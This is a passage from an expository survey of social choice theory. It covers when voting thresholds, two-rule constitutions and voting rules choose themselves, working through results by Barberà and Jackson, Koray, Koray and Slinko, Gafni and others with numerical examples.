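| Threshold | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.251 |
| 2 | **0.680** | 0.605 | 0.465 |
| 3 | 0.678 | **0.717** | 0.717 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.684 | **0.824** |
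| 5 | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.821 |

Everybody wants to raise a threshold of one and lower a threshold of five. At a threshold of four, voters 1 to 4 prefer three, and four votes are enough to change it. At three, voters 1 to 3 prefer two, and three votes are enough. At two, voters 4 and 5 prefer three, and two votes are enough. The group can therefore alternate between two and three indefinitely.

### How common the problem is

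If all voters have the same probability of favouring reform, they all want simple majority, whatever that probability is. Simple majority is then the only self-stable threshold when $n$ is odd. When $n$ is even, a threshold of exactly half the votes is also self-stable, because voters are indifferent between it and simple majority.

Groups with only two types of voter, like the conservatives and reformers above, always have at least one self-stable threshold, though it may not be simple majority. Groups with three or more types may have none. The five-voter example still holds if the probabilities change slightly, because small changes don't affect the voters' preferences between thresholds.

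Barberà and Jackson also show that, in one sense, at most half of all possible groups lack a self-stable threshold. If a group lacks one, replacing every $p_i$ with $1-p_i$ always produces a group that has one. The people most likely to want reform become the least likely. For the five-voter group, this changes the peaks to 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2. A threshold of four is then self-stable, because only two people want to lower it and that takes four votes.

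A group can also avoid the problem by ruling out thresholds below simple majority. The median of the voters' peaks, recalculated for the remaining thresholds, is then always self-stable. For the original five voters it is three, because those who wanted two can no longer propose it. A separate reason to exclude such low thresholds is that if two voters out of five can pass a reform, two others can pass its reversal, and the group may keep switching between the two. That danger is smaller for decisions that a group can't easily undo, such as going to war or giving a professor tenure.

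### Separating amendments from ordinary decisions

A *two-rule constitution* is a pair $(s, S)$, where $s$ is the voting threshold for ordinary decisions and $S$ is the threshold for changing $s$. It is self-stable if there is no threshold that $S$ or more voters strictly prefer to $s$. The US Senate passes bills by majority, but a bill's opponents can block a final vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to hold one. Changing the Senate's rules requires two thirds, so Barberà and Jackson suggest thinking of its constitution as (60%, 67%).

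The five voters keep changing the threshold because each change also changes how many votes the next one needs. Raising the threshold from two to three takes two votes, and lowering it again takes three. If every change took three votes, a threshold of two would stay, since only voters 4 and 5 want to change it. If every change took four votes, a threshold of three would stay, since only voters 1 to 3 want to lower it. So (2, 3) and (3, 4) are self-stable constitutions, even though the group has no self-stable single rule.

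Two kinds of constitution are self-stable for every group. One uses simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for amendments. Simple majority always satisfies the larger camp, so it gives the voters the highest total utility. No other threshold can make all of them better off, so at least one will vote against any change. The other kind uses the median of the voters' preferred thresholds for ordinary decisions and at least a simple majority for amendments. No more than half of the voters want a threshold above the median, and no more than half want one below it, so neither side has enough votes to amend it.

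The median depends on who the voters are, but a constitution that uses majority rule for ordinary decisions and requires unanimity for amendments is self-stable for any group. If $n$ is odd, the same is true of majority rule with an amendment threshold of $n-1$. Every other fixed pair of thresholds fails to be self-stable for some group.

Unanimity makes amendments very hard, so it is useful to know when a lower amendment threshold $S$ is enough to protect simple majority. Because preferences are single-peaked, it is enough to compare simple majority with the thresholds one vote lower and one vote higher. The constitution is self-stable if and only if fewer than $S$ voters prefer the lower threshold and fewer than $S$ prefer the higher one.

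Barberà and Jackson translate this into a condition on the probabilities. Let $z_i = p_i/(1-p_i)$ be voter $i$'s odds of favouring reform. For an even number of voters, simple majority with amendment threshold $S$ is self-stable if

$$n - S \;<\; \#\Big\{\, i : z_i \ge \sum_{k \neq i} \lambda^i_k z_k \Big\} \;<\; S,$$

where # means "the number of" and the weights $\lambda^i_k$ add up to one for each voter $i$. The set in the middle contains the voters whose odds are at least as high as a weighted average of everyone else's. These are the voters who would be no worse off if the threshold were one vote lower. The condition is also very nearly necessary. With an amendment threshold of two thirds, it requires that more than a third but less than two thirds of the voters have above-average odds.

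A lopsided group of 11 reformers and 5 conservatives, with the same probabilities as before, violates the condition. A simple majority is nine votes, and two thirds of sixteen, rounded up, is eleven. The reformers most prefer a threshold of six votes for passing laws, so all eleven would vote to lower it from nine, which is enough to amend the rule. The common combination of a simple majority for laws and two thirds for amendments is therefore unstable in this group.

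All these results assume that voters' opinions are independent. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops this assumption and lets voters share any belief about who will be on whose side. When the number of voters is odd, simple majority with unanimous amendment remains stable under every such belief, but a high threshold for ordinary decisions may not be stable. Suppose a group consists of three equal blocs and needs more than two thirds of the votes to pass anything. Its members expect three equally likely reforms, each supported by a different pair of blocs. None can pass, although every voter wants two of the three. Lowering the threshold to two thirds would raise each voter's chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. Everyone would vote for the change, so even a unanimity requirement couldn't prevent it.

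### Do only self-stable constitutions endure?

Barberà and Jackson argue that only self-stable constitutions will endure. In their 2002 version, they explain that a group will eventually leave a rule that enough of its members want to replace, but will stay with a self-stable rule once it reaches one.

They give a real example from California. Until 2000, school bonds there needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change this requirement through a ballot proposition. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% after winning 53.4% of the vote, less than the new threshold. The result fits the theory, since a demanding rule is easy to remove when a simple majority can amend it.

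The European Union's move away from unanimity also fits the theory, which predicts that a group using unanimity for everything, including changes to the rule, will give it up only if every member wants to. Gafni cites the Treaty of Lisbon, which moved many policy areas to qualified majority voting. Gafni also cites a textbook's explanation that Britain accepted earlier moves of this kind because its Conservative government wanted to liberalise markets and was willing to give up its own veto to stop other countries from blocking liberalisation with theirs.

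But an unstable rule can last if nobody bothers to replace it. The model leaves out the effort of organising a vote and doesn't specify who makes proposals. In the five-voter example, lowering the threshold from three to two raises the utility of voters 1 to 3 by about 0.002, or one more decision won in every 500. If a vote on the threshold takes any time or goodwill, they may well leave it at three. Self-instability is better evidence that a rule will change when many people would gain a lot from the change.

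A self-stable constitution can also disappear if people ignore its amendment rule. The model doesn't cover this case, because it includes only changes that follow the existing rules. Gafni's example is the unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, which required all thirteen states to consent to any amendment. The framers of the 1787 Constitution didn't try to meet this requirement. They wrote that ratification by nine states would be enough to establish the new constitution among the states that ratified it.

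Gafni has a related doubt about two-rule constitutions. Whoever wins ordinary votes may control budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the amendment rule ineffective. In practice, the group would then be back to deciding everything by the single rule $s$.

The claim that only self-stable constitutions endure is therefore too strong if taken literally. Barberà and Jackson write that many other factors affect which constitutions last, and that a self-stable one should last only while the society's views remain similar. They also suggest using roll-call records to test the prediction that senators who vote for change more often than their colleagues will oppose proposals to raise the number of votes needed to end debate.

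### Why the results differ from Koray's

Koray found that only dictatorships always choose themselves. Here, simple majority is stable in many groups, and every group has a stable two-rule constitution. Several assumptions contribute to this difference.

Koray's voters choose among three or more known alternatives, and majorities over these can form cycles. In the self-stability model, each decision has only two options, so cycles cannot form. There are more than two possible thresholds, but single-peaked preferences prevent cycles in the votes on them as long as the amendment rule stays fixed. Koray requires a rule to win a vote in which it has no special status, while a self-stable threshold only has to avoid losing, because the incumbent stays if too few people support a replacement. Koray also requires a rule to pass at every profile, whereas self-stability is a property of a rule in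 one particular group.

The set of rules that voters can propose may matter most. Thresholds are anonymous, so nobody in Barberà and Jackson's model can propose a dictatorship or any other rule that gives some voters more power than others. Gafni allows such proposals and gets a result much closer to Koray's.

Suppose five voters each favour a reform with probability 1/2. Under simple majority, a voter wins if at least two of the other four agree with her, which happens with probability 11/16, or about 0.69. Now three of them propose to exclude the other two and decide by majority among themselves. Each of the three would then win with probability 3/4. They have three of the five votes, so their proposal passes under the simple majority rule it replaces. In Barberà and Jackson's model, the same five voters would all have preferred simple majority, because excluding people wasn't an option.

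The process can stop at three voters. Under the new rule, any two of them who agree already get what they want. A different rule could help one of the two only when they disagree, and then at the other's expense. So no two of them will both strictly prefer a replacement. This argument assumes that indifferent voters side with the status quo. Gafni proves that if they may vote for change instead, and everyone is equally likely to favour or oppose a reform, then dictatorship is the only stable rule among those that respect unanimous votes and under which extra support never hurts a reform.

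Azrieli and Kim (2016), in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, had already studied rules that give voters different weights, as many international organisations do. They found that very few of these rules are self-stable. Gafni, whose own model leads to the same list, describes the self-stable rules as those under which one or two people are always enough to form a minimal winning group. The list includes dictatorship, majority among three voters, and rules under which one person has a veto but needs a partner to pass anything. Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *Minimal Stable Voting Rules*, assumes that voters want power rather than particular outcomes. Gafni reports that, under some further conditions, this approach leaves only dictatorships among weighted rules.

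### When voters know more or look further ahead

Barberà and Jackson also consider a vote on the threshold held just before a decision, when people already know whether they favour the reform. They conclude that such a vote never matters, because if the reform's supporters have enough votes to pass it, they don't need to lower the threshold, and if they don't have enough, they can't lower it either.

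This reasoning works only if the threshold is above half. Suppose a group of five has a threshold of two, and two members support a reform. The three opponents can raise the threshold to three, since this also takes only two votes, and the reform then fails.

*On the (robust) ex post stability of constitutions* (Jeong and Kim, 2024) analyses the case in which everybody's preferences are known. According to Gafni's summary, a single rule is stable in this case exactly when a group and its opponents could never both have enough votes to win. Among thresholds, that means anything above half. In *Stable constitutions* (Jeong and Kim, 2023), voters may know their own preferences but not those of others. Among two-rule constitutions made up of anonymous rules, the same ones are stable in both cases.

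Whether simple majority is stable therefore depends on when the group votes on its rules. It may be unstable before the issues arise, as it is for the four conservatives and six reformers, but the same group cannot overturn it once everyone knows the issue and where they stand on it.

All of these models treat voters as short-sighted. Suppose the ten voters start with simple majority, a threshold of six. The reformers lower it to four, their favourite. But the four conservatives now have enough votes to raise it to eight, which leaves the reformers with a worse rule than they started with and too few votes to change it back. If the reformers had thought ahead, they would have lowered the threshold only to five, where the conservatives are one vote short of raising it.

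Gafni models this kind of foresight with *stable sets*, which Kultti and Miettinen had already applied to voting rules in 2007. In a stable set of rules, no group with enough votes wants to start a series of changes from one rule in the set to another. From any rule outside the set, some group with enough votes wants to start a series of changes that ends inside it. Gafni calculates which weighted majority rules belong to every stable set when there are three, four or five voters, each equally likely to favour or oppose a reform. With four or five voters, foresight makes some additional rules stable. Some of these are better for the group as measured by the product of the voters' utilities, which penalises rules that leave anyone very badly off.

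### What chooses the amendment rule?

A two-rule constitution settles how to change $s$, but the group may also want to change $S$. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in *The Calculus of Consent* in 1962. The group needs a further rule to adopt any rule for constitutional decisions, another to adopt that one, and so on without end. Barberà and Jackson quote the passage and remark that Buchanan and Tullock avoided the question by concentrating on unanimous consent. Barberà and Jackson's own model stops after two levels. They note that one could add a rule for amending the pair $(s, S)$, then another for amending that rule, and that a constitution with only two rules in effect uses $S$ at all higher levels.

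The amendment threshold $S$ may give no protection unless it also governs changes to itself. Suppose the five voters adopt simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for amendments, the constitution (3, 5). Voters 1 to 3 would rather have an ordinary threshold of two. If a simple majority can change the amendment rule, they can lower it from five to three and then lower the ordinary threshold to two, so the unanimity requirement protects nothing. If changing the amendment rule also takes all five votes, voters 4 and 5 can refuse, and they have good reason to, because both prefer an ordinary threshold of three to one of two. California's two-thirds rule for school bonds lacked this protection.

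Some answers to the regress are pessimistic, such as Nicolas Houy's 2004 paper *A note on the impossibility of a set of constitutions stable at different levels*, and others are optimistic, such as Takahiro Suzuki and Masahide Horita's 2023 paper *A Society Can Always Decide How to Decide*.

In Koray's setting, whether the regress ends can depend on which rules are available. When the nineteen voters choose among the four rules, each rule chooses itself, so a vote on which rule to use for that choice reproduces the original disagreement, as does every later vote. When only Borda and the Condorcet rule are available, both choose the Condorcet rule. The group then gets b whichever of the two it uses to decide between them, so it doesn't need another vote.

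## 2003 to 2025: excluding some rival rules or some preferences

The nineteen voters could settle on the Condorcet rule because their menu held only that rule and Borda. Koray's theorem, by contrast, requires a rule to choose itself from every finite menu of neutral rules, including menus with rules that no group would want, and at every profile, including those with majority cycles. One can relax the first requirement by limiting which rules may compete, or the second by limiting which rankings the voters may have. Bulent Unel tried both in a master's thesis, *Explorations of self-selective social choice functions* (1999), and only limiting the rankings led to rules other than dictatorship.

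### Rules that look only at first choices

A rule is *tops-only* if its winner depends only on which alternative each voter ranks first. Plurality is tops-only if its tie-breaker is too, but Borda isn't, because it also counts lower places. Restricting the competition to tops-only rules removes some of the strangest rivals in Koray's proof, such as "choose whatever voter 1 ranks third". But Koray and Unel (2003) proved in *Characterization of self-selective social choice functions on the tops-only domain* that a neutral, unanimous and tops-only rule that always chooses itself over tops-only rivals is still dictatorial.

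The restriction fails because dictatorships are tops-only, so it does not exclude them. One of them defeated plurality in the earlier cycle of a b c, b c a and c a b. Each voter's dictatorship chooses the alternative that voter ranks first, so dictatorships alone are enough to defeat plurality.

*Three essays on social choice theory*, a 2025 thesis, studies selection-closedness, a weaker requirement on a set of rules instead of a single rule. Among tops-only rules, a set of neutral rules meets this requirement if and only if every member is self-selective. If the members are also unanimous, they are again all dictatorships.

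### Restricting rules through their outcomes

Koray and Slinko had more success with a different restriction, testing a rule only against a given class of rivals. In their first report, *On consistent social choice functions* (2001), they found several classes for which a rule can pass without being a dictatorship or an anti-dictatorship. Their later paper describes all the rules that pass for a large family of such classes.

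A *constitutional restriction* in their sense limits the rules a group may use by specifying which alternatives may win. Formally, it is a correspondence $\pi$ that assigns a set of permitted alternatives $\pi(R)$ to each profile $R$. A rule may compete only if it chooses a permitted alternative at every profile.

Koray and Slinko work mainly with three restrictions. The first permits every alternative, which gives Koray's original test. The second permits only efficient alternatives, and the third permits only alternatives that at least one voter ranks first. In the earlier example, two voters ranked a b c d e and a third ranked e b c d a. All three prefer b to c and d, so the efficient alternatives are a, b and e. Only a and e are ranked first by any voter. Borda chooses b, so a group that permits only first choices would have to exclude Borda. A group that permits all efficient alternatives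 could keep it, since Borda never chooses an inefficient one.

Their main theorem covers restrictions that meet three conditions:

- The restriction is *neutral*, so it treats all alternatives alike.
- It is *hereditary*. If some alternatives are permitted and everything else drops off the ballot, they are all still permitted. In symbols, $\pi(R|_X) = X$ for every non-empty set $X$ inside $\pi(R)$.
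- It is *tops-inclusive*, which has two parts. It always permits every voter's first choice. And if it permits an inefficient alternative at even one profile, it must permit every voter's second choice at all profiles.

Efficiency is hereditary because removing alternatives can't create a new one that everybody prefers. The first part of tops-inclusiveness expresses respect for individuals, since the constitution should not forbid any voter's favourite outcome. Koray and Slinko admit that the second part looks technical but defend it as a matter of fairness. An inefficient alternative is at best somebody's second choice. If the constitution lets one voter's second choice win although everyone prefers something else, it should not exclude other voters' second choices. The second part has no effect for a group that permits only efficient alternatives.

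These conditions exclude some reasonable restrictions. Suppose a group permits only the Condorcet winner when there is one, and every alternative when there isn't. At the profile of the nineteen voters, this forbids a, c and d, each of which is some voters' favourite. The restriction isn't hereditary either. In the cycle of a b c, b c a and c a b, it permits all three alternatives, but if c is removed, a beats b and b is no longer permitted.

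The set of rivals must also cover every permitted alternative, meaning that at each profile, each permitted alternative must have at least one rule in the set that chooses it. The dictatorships cover all first choices but not all efficient alternatives, because an efficient alternative, such as b in the Borda example, may be nobody's favourite.

The theorem then says that, with at least three voters, a rule that stays within the restriction and is self-selective against such a set of rivals must be one of two kinds. Either it is dictatorial, or it always chooses the permitted alternative that one fixed voter likes least:

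$$F(R) = \min R_i\,|_{\pi(R)}.$$

Without any restriction, this second rule is the ordinary anti-dictatorship, so the theorem includes the version of Koray's result that doesn't assume unanimity. If only voters' first choices may win, the second rule picks the one the fixed voter likes least. This rule is unanimous, but Koray and Unel's theorem doesn't cover it because it isn't tops-only. It depends on how the fixed voter ranks other people's favourites.

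Koray and Slinko describe the efficient version, which they call the Pareto anti-dictatorship, as one of the most interesting rules of this kind. It is also neutral and unanimous. They add that their results don't depend on neutrality, as long as the alternatives have a fixed numbering on the ballot.

### A worked example with three voters

Suppose three voters rank three alternatives as follows and use the Pareto anti-dictatorship with voter 1 as the fixed voter.

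| Voter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | d |
| 2 | b | d | a |
| 3 | a | b | d |

Everybody prefers b to d, so d is inefficient. Each of a and b is somebody's first choice, so both are efficient. Voter 1 prefers b to a, and the rule chooses a.

Suppose the voters use this rule to choose between the rule itself and a rival, "choose whatever voter 1 ranks third", which would choose d. Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to d, so they rank the current rule first. Voter 2 prefers d, so he ranks the rival first. Since the voters disagree, both rules count as efficient, and the current rule picks the one voter 1 likes less, which is the rival.

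In the original vote, d couldn't win because everybody preferred b. But no rule on the menu chooses b, so the menu contains nothing that everybody prefers to the rival rule. The same thing happens if b drops out of the original vote. Both a and d are then efficient, and the winner changes from a to d. The rule therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so by Koray's theorem it had to fail to choose itself in some case.

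If the group permits only rules that choose efficient alternatives, the rival is excluded, because it chooses an inefficient one at this profile. Every permitted rival chooses a or b here. Plurality chooses b, which has two first places, and so does Borda, which gives b 5 points, a 3 and d 1. Voter 1 prefers b, so she ranks both rules above the current one. Voter 3 prefers a, so he ranks the current rule first, which makes it efficient. The current rule is therefore the efficient rule that voter 1 likes least, so it chooses itself.

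How ties are broken matters when a rival also chooses a, as the dictatorship of voter 3 does. If everybody ranks this dictatorship directly above the current rule, the current rule is inefficient and can't win. If everybody ranks it directly below, the dictatorship is inefficient and the current rule still chooses itself. The rule passes Koray's test because the test requires only one way of breaking ties to succeed.

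The same reasoning works at any profile. If every voter ranks the current rule above all rivals with the same winner, those rivals are inefficient. The remaining rivals choose other efficient alternatives, and none of these is better for everybody than the current rule's winner, so the current rule stays efficient. Voter 1 likes that winner less than any other efficient alternative, so she ranks the current rule last among the efficient rules.

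### The link with cloning

In that argument, rules with the same winner act like clones of a candidate. The argument works because the clones can be ordered so that they don't affect which alternatives are efficient. Koray and Slinko turn this into a general condition, which they call resistance to cloning of essential alternatives, where "essential" means permitted. Suppose all the forbidden alternatives and some of the permitted ones drop out, and each remaining one may acquire clones that stand next to it on every ballot. The restriction is resistant to cloning if, for some ordering of the clones, the permitted alternatives are then exactly the originals that remain.

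Efficiency and the restriction to first choices both meet this condition. In both cases, putting each original above its clones on every ballot is enough. Koray and Slinko prove that if a neutral restriction is resistant to cloning, the rule that picks a fixed voter's least-liked permitted alternative is self-selective against any class of rivals that stay within the restriction. The same is true of the rule that picks the fixed voter's favourite permitted alternative, which is an ordinary dictatorship when the restriction is tops-inclusive. They leave open which other neutral restrictions are resistant to cloning.

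### Why only two kinds of rule remain

Like the proof of Koray's theorem, this one starts by showing that a self-selective rule keeps its winner when losers drop out, but here the forbidden alternatives must drop out too, because no permitted rule chooses them and they have no counterpart on the menu. In the three-voter example, dropping b alone changes the winner, but dropping d alone does not.

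This weaker form of independence still produces a collective ranking of the permitted alternatives at each profile. Because the restriction is hereditary, permitted alternatives stay permitted on shorter ballots, and the ranking has no cycles for the same reason as before. A decisive group is still one that gets its way against everybody else, but now only comparisons between permitted alternatives count. For any group, it is still true that either the group or the rest of the electorate is decisive, but not both.

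With three voters, either voter 1 is decisive alone or voters 2 and 3 are decisive together. A decisive pair always contains a voter who is decisive alone. The argument for this in Koray's theorem used the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b, and it still works here because all three alternatives are permitted, since each is some voter's first choice. So at least one voter is decisive alone. All three cannot be, because at that same profile the first voter would put a above c, the third would put c above b, and the second would put b above a, which is a cycle.

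That leaves the cases where one or two voters are decisive alone. Suppose only voter 1 is decisive alone. Since voter 2 is not, voters 1 and 3 are decisive together. Likewise, voters 1 and 2 are decisive together because voter 3 is not decisive alone. Voter 1 therefore wins every disagreement, with or without allies, so she is a dictator.

Suppose instead that voters 2 and 3 are each decisive alone and voter 1 is not. Since voter 2 is decisive, voters 1 and 3 together are not, and since voter 3 is decisive, voters 1 and 2 together are not. Voter 1 therefore loses whenever anyone disagrees with her. If only efficient alternatives are permitted, someone always disagrees, because y would not be efficient if all three voters preferred x to y. So voter 1 loses every comparison, and the winner is the efficient alternative she likes least.

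The proof of Koray's theorem excluded this second case with a profile at which everybody prefers z to y, so unanimity puts z above y. But y is then inefficient, and once inefficient alternatives are forbidden, no rule on the menu can choose it. The rule therefore doesn't have to compare z with y.

When a restriction sometimes permits inefficient alternatives, the second part of tops-inclusiveness provides profiles that settle the comparisons on which everyone agrees. For larger electorates, Koray and Slinko show how decisive groups combine until the same two cases remain.

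### Does the new rule treat anybody unfairly?

Koray and Slinko write that a rule of the second kind "does not give anybody an unfair advantage", and that its choice is always efficient and depends on everyone's opinion. The last two claims are correct for the Pareto anti-dictatorship, since every voter's ranking can affect which alternatives are efficient, but the claim about fairness is harder to accept.

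The rule is not anonymous, because it gives voter 1 a different role from everybody else. If voters 1 and 3 in the example trade ballots, the winner changes from a to b, although the group's rankings are the same as before. When everybody is honest, the rule disadvantages voter 1 and benefits those who disagree with her. Voter 3 gets his favourite, a, although the other two rank b first and he ranks it second.

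Voter 1 can do much better by lying. If she ranks b last, b is still efficient because voter 2 ranks it first. It is now the worst efficient alternative on her ballot, so the rule chooses b, her true favourite. She can make any alternative that another voter ranks first win by ranking it last. Koray's voters know each other's rankings, so she knows which alternatives these are. If another voter shares her favourite, she can get it chosen by lying, just as a dictator could, provided that the others don't respond.

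More importantly, both kinds of rule that the theorem allows single out one voter. With three or more voters, no restriction that meets Koray and Slinko's conditions therefore lets an anonymous rule pass against a set of rivals that covers every permitted alternative. Excluding inefficient rules avoids Koray's conclusion that the rule must be dictatorial, but it doesn't help a group that wants to treat its members equally.

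### Why some looser restrictions leave only dictatorship

Koray and Slinko found that several restrictions looser than efficiency allow fewer rules than either efficiency or no restriction.

One of these restrictions permits an alternative if fewer than $q$ others are better for everybody, where $q$ is a fixed number. For $q = 1$ this is efficiency. Suppose that $q = 2$ and that three voters choosing between b and e all prefer b. Only b is better for everybody than e, so e is permitted, and the rule that picks voter 1's least-liked permitted alternative chooses e. Now suppose the voters use this rule to choose among itself, plurality and Borda. Plurality and Borda both choose b, so both are better for everybody than the current rule. The current rule is therefore not permitted, and it rejects itself however the voters break ties.

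The corresponding rules pass at this profile if the group permits only efficient alternatives or permits everything. In the first case e is not permitted, so the rule chooses b, as plurality and Borda do. In the second case the rule chooses e and comes last on voter 1's ballot, but no limit prevents it from choosing itself. The problem arises under the intermediate restriction because e is permitted only while b has no clones.

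Koray and Slinko give a similar example for a restriction that permits any alternative that somebody ranks first or second. One voter ranks a c d b, and the other two rank b a d c, so a, b and c are permitted. The rule that picks voter 2's least-liked permitted alternative chooses c. The menu also contains Borda and the dictatorship of voter 1, which both choose a, and plurality, which chooses b. Voter 1 ranks c second, but two rules choose his favorite, a, so the rule that chooses c is third on his ballot for rules. It is last on the other two ballots, so nobody ranks it first or second and it is not permitted to win.

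Neither of these looser restrictions is resistant to cloning, so rules of the second kind fail. Since the main theorem leaves no third kind, only dictatorship passes. With three or more voters, the results are as follows:

| Permitted alternatives | Rules that pass |
|---|---|
| All | Dictatorship; one fixed voter's least-liked alternative |
| Efficient ones | Dictatorship; one fixed voter's least-liked efficient alternative |
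| Those that somebody ranks first | Dictatorship; the one of these that a fixed voter likes least |
| Those that somebody ranks among the top $q$, with $q \ge 2$ | Dictatorship |
| Those with fewer than $q$ others that everybody prefers, with $q \ge 2$ | Dictatorship |

A group that hopes to escape Koray's result by excluding the worst rules therefore has to check how the restriction works when several rules choose the same winner, because the exclusion may not help. Somebody must also set the restriction before the vote on rules begins, and it isn't obvious who would do that for AI feedback.

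Restrictions outside Koray and Slinko's conditions may do better. Koray and Slinko suspected that self-selectivity suits Condorcet-consistent rules better than scoring rules such as Borda, and they asked whether any Condorcet-consistent rule passes. If only Condorcet-consistent rules may compete, they all choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so the voters are indifferent among them and each rule can choose itself. Rules can fail only when there is no Condorcet winner, as when the three versions of the Copeland rule with different tie-breakers defeat each other in a cycle. Altuntaş therefore limited the rivals to particular single-winner versions of generalized Condorcet rules, and found that some non-dictatorial rules pass. According to *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, a 2024 paper by Kerman and Koray also escapes the impossibility by restricting the rivals.

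### Single-peaked preferences

A constitution can forbid a voting rule but can't stop people from holding certain opinions, so results that rely on limits to voters' rankings apply only to groups whose members happen to have suitable preferences. The best-known suitable preferences are single-peaked, like those of Barberà and Jackson's voters over thresholds. Voters can have single-peaked preferences over any alternatives that lie along a line.

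Single-peaked preferences can't produce the cycle of a b c, b c a and c a b. In that cycle, each alternative is some voter's last choice. When preferences are single-peaked, every voter prefers the middle one of any three alternatives to at least one of the other two, so nobody ranks it last. This rules out the standard example against majority rule, and *Explorations of self-selective social choice functions* showed that some non-dictatorial rules are self-selective under such preferences.

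Suppose five people have to choose a library's closing time, and their favourites are 5, 6, 8, 9 and 9 p.m. The *median rule* chooses the middle favourite, 8 p.m. If the group votes between this rule and one that would choose 6 p.m., the two people who want to close early support the rival, and the other three support the median rule.

The same thing happens on larger menus if the rules are ordered by the times they would choose. Three of the five people have favourites at 8 or earlier, so they never prefer a later time to 8, and three have favourites at 8 or later, so they never prefer an earlier one. The middle favourite is still 8, whatever other times the rival rules would choose.

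A similar argument works for the rule that chooses the second-earliest favourite, which is 6 p.m. Two people have favourites at 6 or earlier, and four have favourites at 6 or later. On any menu that includes a rule choosing 6, the second-earliest favourite is still 6, so this rule also passes. It does so even though a majority would rather close at 8.

*Constitutionally consistent voting rules over single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya, 2019) identifies all the anonymous and unanimous rules that pass a test of this kind. A group can use its rule to choose an alternative directly, or to choose a rule from a menu that includes its own and then use the chosen rule to pick the alternative. The test requires both methods to give the same final outcome for every such menu. A different rule may win the vote on rules if it leads to that outcome, so ties between rules with the same winner cause no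 difficulty.

The rules that pass are *cumulative-threshold rules*. In the library example, such a rule goes through the times from earliest to latest, counts the people whose favourite is at or before each one, and selects the first time for which this count exceeds a threshold. A threshold of zero selects the earliest favourite, a threshold of two selects the median, and a threshold of four selects the latest. The threshold may fall from one time to the next, but it may not rise. A mirror-image version starts from the latest time.

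Bhattacharya considers a second model in which the alternatives are all the numbers between 0 and 1. If the rule must also be continuous, so that small changes in the votes can't make the outcome jump, only the *k-median rules* remain. These put the voters' favourite numbers in order and choose the one at a fixed position.

So when preferences are single-peaked, a rule can treat voters equally and still be stable under this test. A group may even have too many stable rules. Those who want the library to close early could propose the rule that picks the earliest favourite, and those who want it to stay open later the rule that picks the latest. Both rules pass the test.

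### When there is a Condorcet winner

*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, by Hermida-Rivera and Kerman, shows that if every profile has a strong Condorcet winner, only one unanimous, neutral and anonymous rule is binary self-selective: the rule that always chooses that winner. A strong Condorcet winner is an alternative that more than half of the voters prefer to each of the others. Voters may otherwise rank the alternatives in any strict order. The same rule is also the only unanimous, neutral and anonymous one that is universally self-selective.

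The Condorcet rule passes because a majority prefers its winner to any other alternative. If a rival rule picks the same winner, the voters can break ties in favour of the Condorcet rule.

To show that no other rule passes, the proof first considers votes with only two options. A self-selective and neutral rule is independent, as before, and an independent and unanimous rule never chooses an inefficient alternative. Suppose that such a rule is also anonymous but lets a minority win. For example, with five voters it chooses x although only two prefer x to y. Now add a third alternative, z:

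| Number of voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x | y | z |
| 1 | y | x | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |

The profile is admissible, because y beats x by three votes to two and beats z by five to none. The rule can't choose z, since everybody prefers y. It can't choose y either, because by independence it would then also choose y when only x and y were on the ballot. So it chooses x, and must still choose x if y drops out. But three voters prefer x to z and two prefer z, so the larger side wins that vote. A neutral and anonymous rule can't favour a side of two in one vote and a side of three in the other, so it must use simple majority whenever there are two options.

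The final step uses the Condorcet rule as the rival. Suppose that at some profile the group's rule doesn't choose the strong Condorcet winner. A majority then prefers the Condorcet rule. Because the vote between the two rules has only two options, the group's rule follows the majority and chooses the Condorcet rule over itself.

The profile of the nineteen voters disqualifies Borda, runoff and plurality at once, since none of them chooses the strong Condorcet winner there.

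This uniqueness is consistent with Bhattacharya's result because it depends on neutrality, which Bhattacharya's characterization doesn't require. With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median favourite is always a strong Condorcet winner, but the rule that picks the earliest favourite also passes Bhattacharya's test. If two people want the library to close at 5 and three want it to close at 9, that rule chooses 5. If 5 and 9 trade places on every ballot, it still chooses 5, whereas a neutral rule would have to switch to 9. A group that has a reason to favour one end of the scale, such as caution about spending, may not want neutrality.

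Anonymity is also necessary. With an odd number of voters, a dictatorship still passes the two-rule test, because a dictator has no more reason to give up power when a Condorcet winner exists than when none does.

Hermida-Rivera and Kerman connect their theorem with two results by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. In 2008, Dasgupta and Maskin showed that majority rule meets five conditions (efficiency, anonymity, neutrality, independence and decisiveness) over a larger class of possible preferences than any other rule. In 2020, they added the condition that no group of voters can gain by lying together, and showed that majority rule is the only rule that meets all six conditions on any restricted set of preferences where some rule can meet them.

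Hermida-Rivera and Kerman's theorem depends heavily on the assumption that a strong Condorcet winner always exists. A group can't know in advance that there will be one, and a rule for future decisions must also cover the cases where there isn't. For the three voters with the cyclic rankings, every Condorcet-consistent rule still has a rival that two of them prefer.

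## 1998 to 2025: weaker tests with ties, lotteries and probabilities

So many rules fail on the cycle of a b c, b c a and c a b because a rule has to name one winner and, whichever it names, two of the three voters prefer another alternative. A rule could instead declare several alternatives tied or return a lottery over the alternatives. One can also accept that common rules sometimes reject themselves and calculate how often.

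### Several winners and families of rules

In 1998, before he published his theorem, Koray studied rules that may return more than one alternative. According to Koray and Slinko, he arrived at the Condorcet rule, which is the maximal neutral self-selective rule of this kind. "Maximal" means that no other such rule allows all the same winners and sometimes more. Koray and Slinko see this as rediscovering an old rule, not finding an interesting new example. A tie also leaves the decision unfinished if the group can carry out only one alternative.

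Breaking ties turns a rule with several winners into an ordinary voting rule, and different ways of breaking them produce a family of different rules. For example, the Borda family includes a rule that gives ties to voter 1's favourite and another that gives them to voter 2's favourite. A group might not care if one replaces the other. Koray and Şenocak (2024), in *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences*, therefore test families of rules instead of single rules, an idea Şenocak had developed in his thesis.
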